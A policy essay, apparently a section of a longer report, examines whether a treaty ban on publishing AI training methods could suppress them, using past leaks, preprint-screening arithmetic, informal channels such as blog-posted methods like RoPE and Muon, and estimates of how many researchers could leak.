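Short technical secrets have leaked before, and their owners have tried to stop them from spreading. CSS, a system introduced around 1996, encrypted films on DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. One of them had worked out the procedure by reverse-engineering a software player whose keys were poorly protected. Its source code leaked within the month. Lawyers began threatening websites in early November, and people responded by posting more copies.

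Programmers around the world wrote hundreds of equivalents of DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Two programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reduced the procedure to 472 bytes, while others printed it on T-shirts, turned it into music files and encoded it as a prime number. In 2001 Seth Schoen wrote it as a poem of 465 haiku. A US appeals court upheld a ban on distributing DeCSS that year, but the procedure remained public. A filter that searched for the original program would have missed the poem and the prime number, which conveyed the same procedure.

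The AACS case involved an even shorter text. AACS protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, and in 2007 a 16-byte key that helped to decrypt them spread online. The body that licensed AACS sent letters demanding that websites remove the key. The news site Digg complied at first, but gave up when its users flooded the site with copies. The licensing body could change the key for future discs, so the leaked one worked only on those already released, but nobody can change a leaked training method this way.

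RC4, a cipher that Ron Rivest designed in 1987, is a better example of successful secrecy. His company, RSA Data Security, sold software that used the cipher but kept the algorithm secret. Although the algorithm is only a few lines long, it stayed out of public view until September 1994, when someone anonymously posted code for it to a mailing list. Other programmers confirmed that the code was genuine by comparing its output with that of licensed software, and it soon spread across the internet.

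These cases support one part of the argument against a ban, which is that legal threats do not make a short text secret again once it is public and many people want it, and can encourage more copying. But the cases do not show that short secrets leak quickly. RC4 stayed secret for seven years and CSS for about three, even though their owners had to give customers working versions that anyone could reverse-engineer. A company can use a training method for years without shipping it to anyone. The examples are also famous because secrecy failed, so they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

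DeCSS and a training recipe also differ in how much they cost to use. Anyone with a home computer and a disc could use DeCSS on the day it appeared. A stolen training recipe, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering skill, though a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for one of its best-known models at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

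That cost offers less protection for methods that improve a finished model. RAND's researchers warn that such methods are often cheap and could let small teams, or even individuals, strengthen models whose weights are already public. Someone with modest hardware could apply a technique like GRPO to a small open model without paying for the original training. That person couldn't use a method for training a frontier model from scratch today, but could keep a copy until the hardware becomes affordable.

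## Preprint servers, code repositories and other public hosts

Even a method short enough to memorise has to reach people who can use it. Most machine learning researchers publish through a handful of websites, whose operators can refuse a document or take it down later. Refusing it works only if someone recognises the forbidden method before the document appears, and taking it down does not remove copies that readers have already made.

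### How a method becomes public

A researcher who finishes a paper usually uploads it to arXiv, a free archive of preprints, which are papers that have not yet gone through peer review. She may also submit it to a conference, post her code on GitHub and post the trained model on Hugging Face. The paper, code and model can all be public months before a conference reviewer responds.

Volunteers with advanced degrees check what arXiv posts. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator might screen ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. Data & Society reports that arXiv's founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, calls this "the one look approximation to peer review". Moderators look for signs that an author doesn't know the field. They would stop a paper claiming that Einstein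 was wrong, but a competent paper about a cheaper way to train language models would pass. A ban that required clearance would also have to reverse the default and keep each paper hidden until a reviewer cleared it.

Conference reviewers read papers much more closely than arXiv's moderators do. In machine learning, conferences largely fill the role that journals have in other sciences, and the largest, NeurIPS, received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. Its reviewers judge whether a method is new and whether it works, so they are better placed to recognise a forbidden one. But reviewing takes months, and NeurIPS lets authors post preprints in the meantime. Another large conference, ICLR, makes submissions public on the reviewing website OpenReview before deciding whether to accept them, and leaves rejected papers there.

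A refusal at that stage would withhold very little. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting in the journal Nature, describes a comparison of about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions. The main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of them. The comparison covered only the abstracts of papers that journals had accepted, but it suggests that a preprint usually contains the main result.

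GitHub, which Microsoft owns, doesn't review code before it is published. The site reported more than 180 million developers in late 2025. Anyone with an account can publish a repository (a folder of files with its editing history), and other users can copy it with one click. Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public models, scans uploads for malicious software but doesn't examine what a training method might achieve.

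| Host | Check before release | Usual response to a complaint | Based in |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Quick look at subject and scholarly standard | Marks the paper withdrawn, keeps earlier versions | United States |
| OpenReview | Set by each conference | Set largely by each conference | United States |
| GitHub | No human review | Disables the repository if the legal notice is valid | United States |
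| Hugging Face | Automated scan for malware | Restricts or disables the upload | United States, with a large French office |

All four hosts are subject to US law, so the US government could change the rules at most of the places where researchers now publish, if its courts allowed it. China has its own preprint servers and code hosts, which a treaty led by the US and China would also cover. Authors could still publish on a host in a country that had not joined the treaty.

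An order to screen papers wouldn't give a host the means to do it, so governments would have to pay for the reviewers or supply them. In its 2025 fiscal year, arXiv had expenses of about $6.7 million and a deficit of $297,000 that Cornell Tech had to cover (Physics Today, 2026). arXiv left Cornell University in July 2026 to become an independent nonprofit.

### The volume of new work

The number of papers is growing faster than the number of people who check them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. Those submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. AI writing tools are part of the cause. The artificial intelligence section has grown fastest, more than sixfold in two years according to The Insider.

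On 1 October arXiv began to limit each author to two new submissions a month. Even so, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers that month. The total might have risen further without the cap, and one month is a short trial. The rule also has an obvious gap, since a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. But the episode shows that even a rule that is easy to check, such as a limit on uploads, may achieve little, and a rule about the content of papers would be much harder to apply.

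Most of these papers have nothing to do with training AI. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science papers for that year, or about 11,400 a month, and only some of those concern machine learning. Nature estimates, according to 72news.ru, that the most popular preprint servers would post more than 900,000 papers in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2022, though that figure counts a paper twice if it appears on two servers.

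### A worked example of screening

Suppose reviewers screen 10,000 manuscripts, 100 of which describe restricted methods, and they catch 95% of the restricted papers and wrongly flag 5% of the others. They would stop 95 restricted papers and miss 5. They would also flag 495 of the 9,900 permitted papers, so only about 16% of the flagged papers would be restricted.

The table applies the same error rates to arXiv's volume. The last row covers the case where the law deters nine in ten researchers with restricted papers from submitting them.

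| Papers screened | Restricted | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, as in the example | 100 | 95 | 5 | 495 |
| 13,732 (computer science, October 2025) | 137 | 130 | 7 | 680 |
| 42,000 (all of arXiv, October 2026) | 420 | 399 | 21 | 2,079 |
| 42,000, with nine in ten authors deterred | 42 | 40 | 2 | 2,098 |

At the October 2026 volume, about 250 restricted papers a year would get through, and nearly 25,000 permitted papers would be held up. Deterrence would cut the number of restricted papers that get through by nine tenths, but it would barely change the number of permitted papers held up. If the ban deterred authors this well, reviewers would hold up more than fifty permitted papers for each restricted paper they caught, and they would spend nearly all their time on authors who had done nothing wrong.

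A second review would clear most of those authors, but it would also let more restricted papers through. If the second reviewer made the same kinds of mistake at the same rates, independently of the first, the 2,079 false alarms would fall to about 104. The second reviewer would also release 20 of the 399 restricted papers that the first had caught, nearly doubling the number missed to 41. Screening only computer science papers would avoid many false alarms without releasing papers already caught, but it would miss any method that an author had filed under statistics or physics.

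A government could afford the labour. If each of the 42,000 papers took an hour to read, the work would occupy about 260 people full time. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $39 million a year, about six times arXiv's budget. It would be harder to find 260 people who can judge new training methods and would rather read papers than do research. Automated classifiers could do part of the work, and Scher suggests using them to speed up review before publication.

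The 95% rate is an illustration, and real reviewers would probably do worse on the most important papers. The evidence on scale-dependent methods suggests that an important advance can look ordinary in small tests. Under a ban, authors would also have a reason to describe their work in less revealing terms, which arXiv's current submitters don't have.

How much a single miss matters depends on the aim of the ban. If the aim is suppression, one miss means the ban has failed completely for that method, because the paper is then public everywhere. If one method a year were as important as the transformer and reviewers had a 95% chance of stopping each, they would have a 40% chance of missing at least one within ten years. At the October volume, reviewers would have to catch more than 99.7% of restricted papers to miss fewer than one a month.

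If the aim is to delay the spread of methods, a missed paper ends the delay only for the method it describes. If secrecy would have held back each method for a year, a screen that missed one paper in twenty would reduce the average delay from 12 months to 11.4. If the aim is to slow research, the same screen would cut the flow of restricted papers on arXiv to a twentieth of its former level, or to one two-hundredth if nine in ten authors also stopped submitting. These figures don't account for the importance of each paper, and a missed one could introduce a method as important as the transformer.

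These figures also hold only if a refused author gives up. If she tried five hosts with separate reviewers, each with a 5% chance of missing the method, there would be a 23% chance that at least one published it. Hosts could prevent this by sharing a list of refused papers, but that list would be a valuable collection of forbidden methods.

### Removing what is already public

arXiv normally keeps a paper permanently once it has been announced. *Withdrawing an article*, arXiv's guide for authors, says that a withdrawal adds a new version marked as withdrawn but leaves the full text of earlier versions available. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers, covering arXiv's whole history up to September 2024. arXiv deletes papers completely far less often. *Monthly Submissions*, an arXiv statistics page, lists 156 deleted articles against 2,980,812 submissions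 by 12 March 2026, or about one in 19,000.

Even a powerful institution can't simply order a host to remove a paper. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked arXiv to take down a paper on AI and scientific discovery because it had no confidence in the data. In its statement, which Slashdot reproduces, the university said it understood that only a paper's authors could request its withdrawal.

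A law could change these policies. SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier, already has a *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy* that provides for deleting a preprint's text and abstract when a journal retracts the corresponding article. arXiv could do the same within minutes of an order. Removing copies held elsewhere would be harder. arXiv allows automated access to its papers, and its *latest news* page announces agreements with two outside preservation services. The Open Journal of Astrophysics, which is built on top of arXiv, keeps its own copy of every paper it publishes in case arXiv goes offline (telescoper, 2026).

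Readers hold many more copies. *Monthly Downloads* records 3.37 billion downloads from arXiv up to August 2025, an average of more than 1,100 per paper. Some of these are automated or repeat downloads, and popular papers get far more than obscure ones. Still, if an important paper were ordered removed a week after it was posted, hundreds or thousands of people would already have saved it.

Companies have tried to recall much larger files. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights together took up more than 200 gigabytes. It published the methods in an open paper but gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta sent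 takedown notices, and GitHub disabled a program that fetched the files, but the weights kept circulating.

Removal can also take down the wrong repositories, as it did after the source code of Claude Code leaked in 2026. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses a language model to write software. On 31 March Anthropic released an update that accidentally included a way to recover the tool's source code, about 512,000 lines, and users copied it to GitHub within hours. The leak didn't include the model's weights or its training method. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of which held only code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Anthropic called this a mistake and narrowed its claim to one repository and 96 copies of it. By then a programmer had published a version rewritten in a different programming language.

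Rewrites like that would be a serious problem for a publication ban. Both companies relied on copyright, which protects the text of a program but not the procedure it carries out. Someone who explains a training method in her own words does not infringe copyright, so governments would need a new legal basis for removing such explanations. An automatic search for copied files would also miss them, as it would have missed the DeCSS poem.

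Sci-Hub, a website that offers free copies of paywalled research papers, has survived a much longer legal campaign since Alexandra Elbakyan founded it in 2011. A US court issued an injunction against it in 2015 and awarded Elsevier $15 million in damages in 2017, and another publisher won $4.8 million later that year. Sci-Hub has repeatedly lost web addresses and moved to new ones, and it still offers more than 80 million papers. However, it largely stopped adding new ones after publishers sued in India and Elbakyan agreed, in December 2020, not to upload their articles while the case continued. She had a reason to comply because she had some hope of winning there.

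The lawsuits barely affected the papers Sci-Hub already had, but one of them greatly reduced the supply of new ones. A publication ban would probably have a similar effect. It could limit what people add to arXiv but could not recall the three million papers there, so it would have to act mostly before release.

### The NeurIPS restriction

Hosts can exclude people more easily than ideas. In March 2026 NeurIPS stated in its handbook for authors that it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the conference was legally required to refuse, including large Chinese technology companies. Chinese scientific bodies objected, and the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding researchers to attend. Within days the organisers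 apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, and limited the restriction to a much narrower list of sanctioned people and organisations.

Reports that NeurIPS restricted sanctioned institutions and then reversed course are broadly correct, though it kept a narrower restriction. The rule depended on where an author worked, so an administrator could have applied it by looking up a name, without understanding the paper. Even this simple rule failed when much of the field refused to accept it. A ban backed by both the US and Chinese governments would face less opposition of this kind, because neither country's researchers could present it as an attack by the other country.

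### What losing the main hosts would cost

Supporters of a ban can argue that excluding forbidden papers from the main hosts would greatly weaken the incentive to publish them, even if the papers survived elsewhere. Researchers publish partly to win readers, jobs and grants. An obscure website offers few of these, and an author couldn't safely put her name on a banned paper. Scientific American quotes a saying among physicists: "If it's not on arXiv, it doesn't exist." arXiv has more than five million monthly users, according to UKSG, an association for scholarly communication, and a new illegal site would start with almost none.

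Few studies measure what authors lose when they cannot post a preprint. The closest evidence comes from a 2007 study by Philip Davis and Michael Fromerth of 2,765 articles from four mathematics journals. Articles that were also on arXiv had received 35% more citations on average. Davis and Fromerth thought the most likely reason was that authors had posted their better papers, so the effect of arXiv itself may be smaller. But all of these articles had appeared in legitimate journals, which a banned paper could not do. Colleagues who used a banned paper might also be afraid to cite it, so its author could lose nearly all the credit that a career depends on.

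Sci-Hub draws a huge audience despite being illegal, but it copies papers whose authors had already earned credit from a journal, and most of those authors did nothing illegal. A site for forbidden methods would need authors willing to take a legal risk for work they could not list on a job application. Some would publish there out of conviction, and others could move to informal channels such as private messages and conversation. Probably few would publish there as a normal part of an academic career.

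Keeping papers off the main hosts does much less to stop a secret state project, which could assign a few people to watch the obscure sites and would need to find only one important paper. Regulators could watch the same sites, and a forbidden paper there would at least be evidence that someone was still doing the research. Scher points out that people who openly defy the rules may publish their results, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects open scientific literature to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

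## Informal channels and the people who carry methods

Some widely used methods first appeared on a personal website or a discussion forum, and a formal paper came later or never. Methods also spread when researchers talk to each other or change jobs. Even if arXiv and GitHub screened every upload perfectly, a ban would still have to deal with these routes.

### Three methods that did not start as papers

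The attention formula ignores word order. Without extra information, a transformer would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same collection of words, so designers have to tell it where each token stands. In early 2021 Jianlin Su proposed a new way to do this on his Chinese-language blog, kexue.fm. His method, rotary position embeddings (RoPE), takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the score is:

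```
(R(m)q)·(R(n)k) = q·R(n-m)k
```

R(m) is a rotation by m times a fixed angle. The positions m and n appear on the right side only as the difference n − m, so two words three places apart are related in the same way at positions 5 and 8 as at positions 1,005 and 1,008.

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built open language models, read Su's posts and tried RoPE. Its *Rotary Embeddings*, published on 20 April 2021, explained the method in English just as Su and his colleagues released a preprint. By then RoPE already had a following among Chinese language researchers, and EleutherAI had added it to four code libraries. In tests on models with more than a billion parameters, training converged about 30% faster with RoPE than with learned positions, and RoPE added only 1–3% to the running time. Meta later used RoPE in its LLaMA models.

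Muon, an optimizer, spread from the United States to China. Keller Jordan announced it on X in October 2024 and then explained it on his website. Jordan noticed that a few patterns usually dominate G, the table of changes that an optimizer makes to the numbers in one layer of a model. Muon evens out their strengths, so that rarer patterns also affect training. Its main step takes two lines:

```
X = G/norm(G)
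5 times: A = X*X^T; X = 3.4445*X+(-4.7750*A+2.0315*A*A)*X
```

The first line scales the table down. Each repetition of the second line brings the strengths of the patterns closer to 1. Five repetitions are enough, even though the result is only approximate. The extra arithmetic adds less than 1% to the computation needed to train a typical language model.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer made training 1.35 times faster in a public speed contest for training a small language model. Jordan did not know whether it would work on models above 20 billion parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. NVIDIA lists GLM-5, another leading Chinese open model, among those trained with Muon. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer, cites Jordan's web post and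 code repository as its references for the method.

Su, whose own method had spread from a Chinese blog to American programmers, also helped to bring this American blogger's method to Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory. After the method attracted attention on Twitter, kexue.fm's *Muon Optimizer Appreciation* explained it to Chinese readers. Su, who had by then joined Moonshot, later wrote about why the company had chosen it.

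The third method came from a Reddit user called bloc97 in June 2023. The first LLaMA models had trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens and failed on much longer ones, because RoPE then produced angles that had not occurred in training. A blogger known as kaiokendev and a team at Meta had separately found that they could partly fix this by dividing every position by, say, four, so that 8,192 tokens fitted into the range used in training. But the angles of neighbouring tokens were then only a quarter as far apart, which made it harder for the model to distinguish their order.

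RoPE turns some pairs of numbers quickly and others slowly, at speeds that depend on a constant called the base, normally 10,000. The Reddit post proposed changing the base:

```
new base = base*s^(d/(d-2))
```

Here s is the stretch and d is the number of entries in a query. With s = 4 and d = 128, the new base is about 40,900. The slowest pair turns at a quarter of its old speed, while the fastest, which best distinguishes neighbours, doesn't change. A surviving copy of the post, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, claims that this works without further training and with little loss of accuracy.

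The developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, added a setting for the base. Su analysed the trick in Chinese, and a reader translated his analysis into English. The user bloc97 and several collaborators developed the idea into a method called YaRN, which extended some models' context to 128,000 tokens. They presented it at the ICLR conference, and their paper cites the Reddit post under its author's username.

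In each case, someone outside the formal publishing system gave enough detail for strangers to try the method, and other people tested it before any journal or conference had accepted it. varunneal, who writes about improvements to Muon, quotes Jordan as saying that he trusts only speed contests, because good results in a paper are weak evidence that an optimizer works. A contest record is easy to check by running the code. Authors who can demonstrate a gain would therefore lose less credit than it might seem if their methods were kept off arXiv. Jordan joined OpenAI soon after publishing his post.

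These examples are famous because the methods succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate what share of important methods begin this way. The channels were also public, and X and Reddit are American companies that a government could order to delete posts, as it could order GitHub to delete code. But a moderator would first have to recognise that one changed constant in a post on a hobbyists' forum was a forbidden method, and the government would have to send a separate order to the operator of Su's own website.

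A ban would probably do more to discourage people from using such posts. EleutherAI, Moonshot and NVIDIA adopted these methods openly, and others learned from their tests which posts were worth reading. If law-abiding companies could not test or recommend a method, someone running a secret project would have to find the ones that work among many that don't. Jordan complains that the research literature is full of optimizers whose inventors claimed large gains that nobody could reproduce.

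### Conversations and job changes

A researcher can pass on a method without publishing anything. She can explain it to a friend at a conference, answer a question in a private chat, or tell an interviewer what she has been working on. Even if an engineer tells a rival only that a certain approach worked at large scale, the rival can stop spending money on the alternatives.

Much more knowledge spreads when people change jobs. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper eventually left Google, most of them to found companies. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Departing engineers have to leave confidential files behind, but they still remember which experiments failed.

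A publication ban would partly stop methods from spreading through hiring, because no lawful company could employ someone to work on forbidden ones. OpenAI could no longer hire someone from Google and openly build on what Google had tried. But people would still know the methods. A halt would also put many specialists out of work just as their skills became illegal to use, and a secret project might be the only employer willing to pay for them.

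### How many people could leak a method

The number of people who would need to keep quiet depends on how much skill and access a leaker needs. Scher and colleagues give several counts in the notes to their draft treaty.

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute to develop a frontier model. This is one executive's opinion about leadership and judgement, and someone he wouldn't trust with the compute could still describe a training method accurately. Scher and his co-authors say that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds.

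For the technical staff of leading AI companies, they added up the names credited on six models:

| Model | People credited |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

They rounded this up to about 5,000 to allow for companies that do not publish such lists, including Anthropic and xAI. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, and each company decides whom to credit, so the true number could easily be twice as high.

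The draft also estimates that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, without naming a source or explaining whether someone who attends two conferences is counted twice. It estimates that between single-digit millions and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, based on 8 million Hugging Face users, about 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and 47 million professional software developers. But many people who start an online course never finish it, and most software developers have never trained a model.

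Perhaps only a few hundred people could lead a frontier project, but any of the 5,000 staff could reveal a method that their employer uses. A conference attendee could probably use a leaked method or find a new one. The millions with basic skill could copy a leaked text and in many cases run the code. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter for frontier work. Governments could contemplate monitoring a group of that size, but it is far too large to keep a method secret.

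### Whether illegality would deter 99.9 percent

*If Anyone Builds It* claims that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. The table below applies that figure to each group. The last column gives the probability of at least one leak in a given year if each person independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking a method that year. For n people, this probability is 1 − 0.999^n.

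| Group | Assumed size | Undeterred at 0.1% | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a frontier project | 150 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 70 | Almost 100% |
| People with basic skill | 10 million | 10,000 | Almost 100% |

Even 99.9% obedience would be far too low to suppress methods. At that rate, even the smallest group would be more likely than not to leak something within five years, and the chance would reach 78% over ten years. Among the staff of the leading companies, a leak would be nearly certain in the first year.

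The calculation assumes that everyone in the group knows something worth leaking. That is roughly true inside the leading companies today, but might not be true of a method found secretly under a ban. If only ten people knew the method, the chance of a leak would be 1% in a year and about 10% over ten years. Keeping the group small would therefore help more than making each member slightly more loyal.

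It also assumes that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's. Colleagues may share the same grievance, or one successful leak may encourage others. Suppose the 5,000 staff belonged to 100 teams of 50, and in any year a whole team either leaked together or kept quiet. Each person's risk would still be 0.1%, but the chance of any leak would fall from 99% to just under 10%, though each leak would be larger. A well-publicised arrest might also make everybody more careful for a while. Differences in reliability between people would not make a leak less likely. If 149 of Luan's 150 were completely reliable and the last had a 15% chance of leaking, the average risk would still be 0.1%, and the chance of a leak would be slightly higher than if all 150 posed the same risk.

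Nobody knows how likely each person is to leak, and 0.1% may be too high. About four million people held United States security clearances in 2017, and government agencies referred 120 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department that year. That is about 0.003% per person. At this rate, 5,000 people would have a 14% chance of producing a leak in a year. The risk could be higher for AI researchers, because agencies don't detect or report every leak, and many people with clearances never see anything an outsider would want. Agencies also vet people before clearing them, whereas the government would not have chosen AI researchers for discretion, and they have spent their careers in a field that rewards openness.

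The 0.1% who ignored the law would also be an unrepresentative group. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some people in the AI industry openly say humanity should give way to AI, and that they may continue their work even if it is illegal. Five such people on the staff of leading companies could do more damage than five average employees. The case for a ban therefore depends on the police finding these holdouts as well as on the law deterring everyone else.

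Scher estimates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative and sensitive to whether people believe the rules will be enforced. That would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 full-time staff at today's leading companies, compared with five if deterrence were 99.9% effective.

The two estimates measure different things, which may explain much of the gap. One covers people who would disobey a law against publishing, while the other covers all the work that would continue, including work in secret government projects. Deterrence has little effect on a researcher whose government has ordered her to break a treaty and will protect her. Scher lists such projects first among the threats that verification would have to address. Their staff would also have good reasons not to publish, so research could continue at several percent of its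 old level while almost nothing appeared in public.

To support the general claim that people and companies obey the law, Scher cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research. Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little deterrence. This supports Scher's condition that enforcement must be credible, but not a figure of 99.9% or 90%, because most of the research concerns ordinary crimes such as theft and drunk driving, and nobody has studied a ban on training methods.

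Nagin's finding suggests that deterrence would work unevenly. A large company has offices, auditors, shareholders and thousands of employees who might report it, so its directors would expect to be caught. Its investors would withdraw for the same reason, and without their money most of the expensive research would stop. An anonymous person who posts a short formula from a borrowed computer is much less likely to be caught. The law would therefore deter organised research, which needs many people and chips, more effectively than it would deter a single leak.

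This makes a large slowdown plausible even if leaks continue. It offers almost no support for the idea that a ban could suppress methods altogether, since even the low end of Scher's range leaves dozens of active researchers.

### What company secrecy shows about leaks

AI companies have been trying to keep methods secret for several years, and their experience is the closest available test of how long such secrets last. Until about 2022, the leading laboratories published most of their important ideas. In March 2023, OpenAI released its report on GPT-4 without details of the model's architecture, size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. According to the Washington Post, Google's research chief Jeff Dean told staff in February 2023 that papers would have to wait until the company had turned the work into products. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google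 DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important.

Some information leaked anyway. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a detailed description of the model. The firm said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and used a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. OpenAI has never confirmed the description. Someone who knows the general design is also still far from having the full training recipe, which has not become public in the same way.

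A company can be slow to notice a theft, as criminal prosecutions show. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from confidential files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in 2022, and Google did not discover the theft until late 2023, after he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. By then he had also taken a role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

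The files on Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres were long and detailed, so Ding had to copy them, which left evidence that prosecutors could show to a jury. Someone who memorised a few equations and explained them at a new job would leave much less evidence. Trade-secret law also lets employees take their general skills with them, and a company may struggle to prove that what a former employee shared was a secret rather than a general skill. A publication ban could avoid that question by making it illegal for anyone to share the method, but prosecutors would still need to prove that a conversation had taken place.

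Employees at an AI company usually have strong reasons to keep its secrets. Many own shares in it, and leaking a valuable method could make those shares worth less. Under a ban, researchers would no longer have this financial reason to keep quiet, and they might believe that the law was wrong. But a ban would also remove the main buyers of their knowledge. Rival companies now offer some AI researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more, partly for what they know, and no lawful company could do so for a forbidden method. Because a ban would change both motives at once, it is hard to predict from the companies' experience which effect would be larger.

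The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is sometimes used as a rough measure of how quickly secrets spread. Open developers publish their weights and generally cannot see the closed companies' methods, so this lag might indicate how long secrecy protects an advantage. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates use different measures, so the difference does not prove that secrets had begun to leak faster.

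Neither figure measures how long a method stays secret, because other factors lengthen or shorten the lag. Open developers often have less compute, so they can know exactly how a closed model works and still take months to match it, which makes secrets look safer than they are. Copying from a closed model's outputs shortens the lag and makes secrets look less safe. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, they could have trained their own models on Claude's answers and gained some of its abilities without learning how Anthropic had trained it. Rivals can also rebuild a method without any leak.

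Company secrecy has not kept competitors more than about a year behind for long, but a few months could matter to a government that wanted time to respond to a new method. A ban would remove most open developers as well as most closed ones, so today's gap between them is weak evidence of how fast a secret project would catch up after a halt.

### Keeping the people at home

Governments have also tried to stop knowledge from leaving by restricting the people who have it. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been told they could not travel abroad freely and had given up their passports. These measures may reduce chance conversations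 and recruitment by foreign companies. They do not prevent anyone from describing a method in a blog post, and Chinese companies were still publishing many of their methods.

For more than a century, Britain similarly tried to keep industrial methods from spreading abroad. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, and in 1750 Parliament raised this to £500 for each worker and a year in prison. Artisans who had already left could lose their property and legal status in Britain if they did not return within six months of an official warning. Other laws banned the export of textile machinery. At the time, a country that wanted Britain's new spinning machines usually needed someone who had worked with them.

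Many artisans left Britain despite a law against their emigration. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 without revealing his trade or carrying any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had built working copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. In 1824 a parliamentary committee heard extensive evidence of this emigration, and Parliament lifted the ban that year. Restrictions on exporting many machines remained until 1843, but smugglers often evaded them.

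Slater's mill opened about twenty years after Arkwright patented his spinning frame. A war, a shortage of American capital and the difficulty of building the machines contributed to that delay. The British ban may have contributed too, but nobody can reliably separate its effect from the others. So the British case is good evidence that a ban can't suppress a method, but it leaves open whether this ban delayed its spread.

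Modern researchers would be harder to contain in one respect, because they can share a method by sending a message, while Slater had to cross an ocean. But Slater could go to the United States, where manufacturers were advertising for people with his skills and the government had no reason to send him back. A treaty that covered both the United States and China would leave a researcher with far fewer places to use a forbidden method openly, and the countries outside it might have too few chips for her to make much use of what she knew.

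## What a written method leaves out

Samuel Slater could rebuild Arkwright's machines from memory because he had spent years working with them. A manufacturer who had only a drawing would probably have needed much longer. If the same is true of machine learning, a leaked paper may be of little use without help from people who have already made the method work. A ban could then work despite some leaks, as long as it kept those people from helping.

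### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for instance, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished knowledge that nobody can write down from knowledge that nobody happens to have written down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he put bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, and social skills, such as sensing what is polite, in separate categories. A reader can't acquire either kind of skill from a text. But much of what experts leave out is ordinary information that they may be keeping secret or may not realise the reader lacks. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. It protects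 a ban much less, because it can leak as soon as somebody mentions it.

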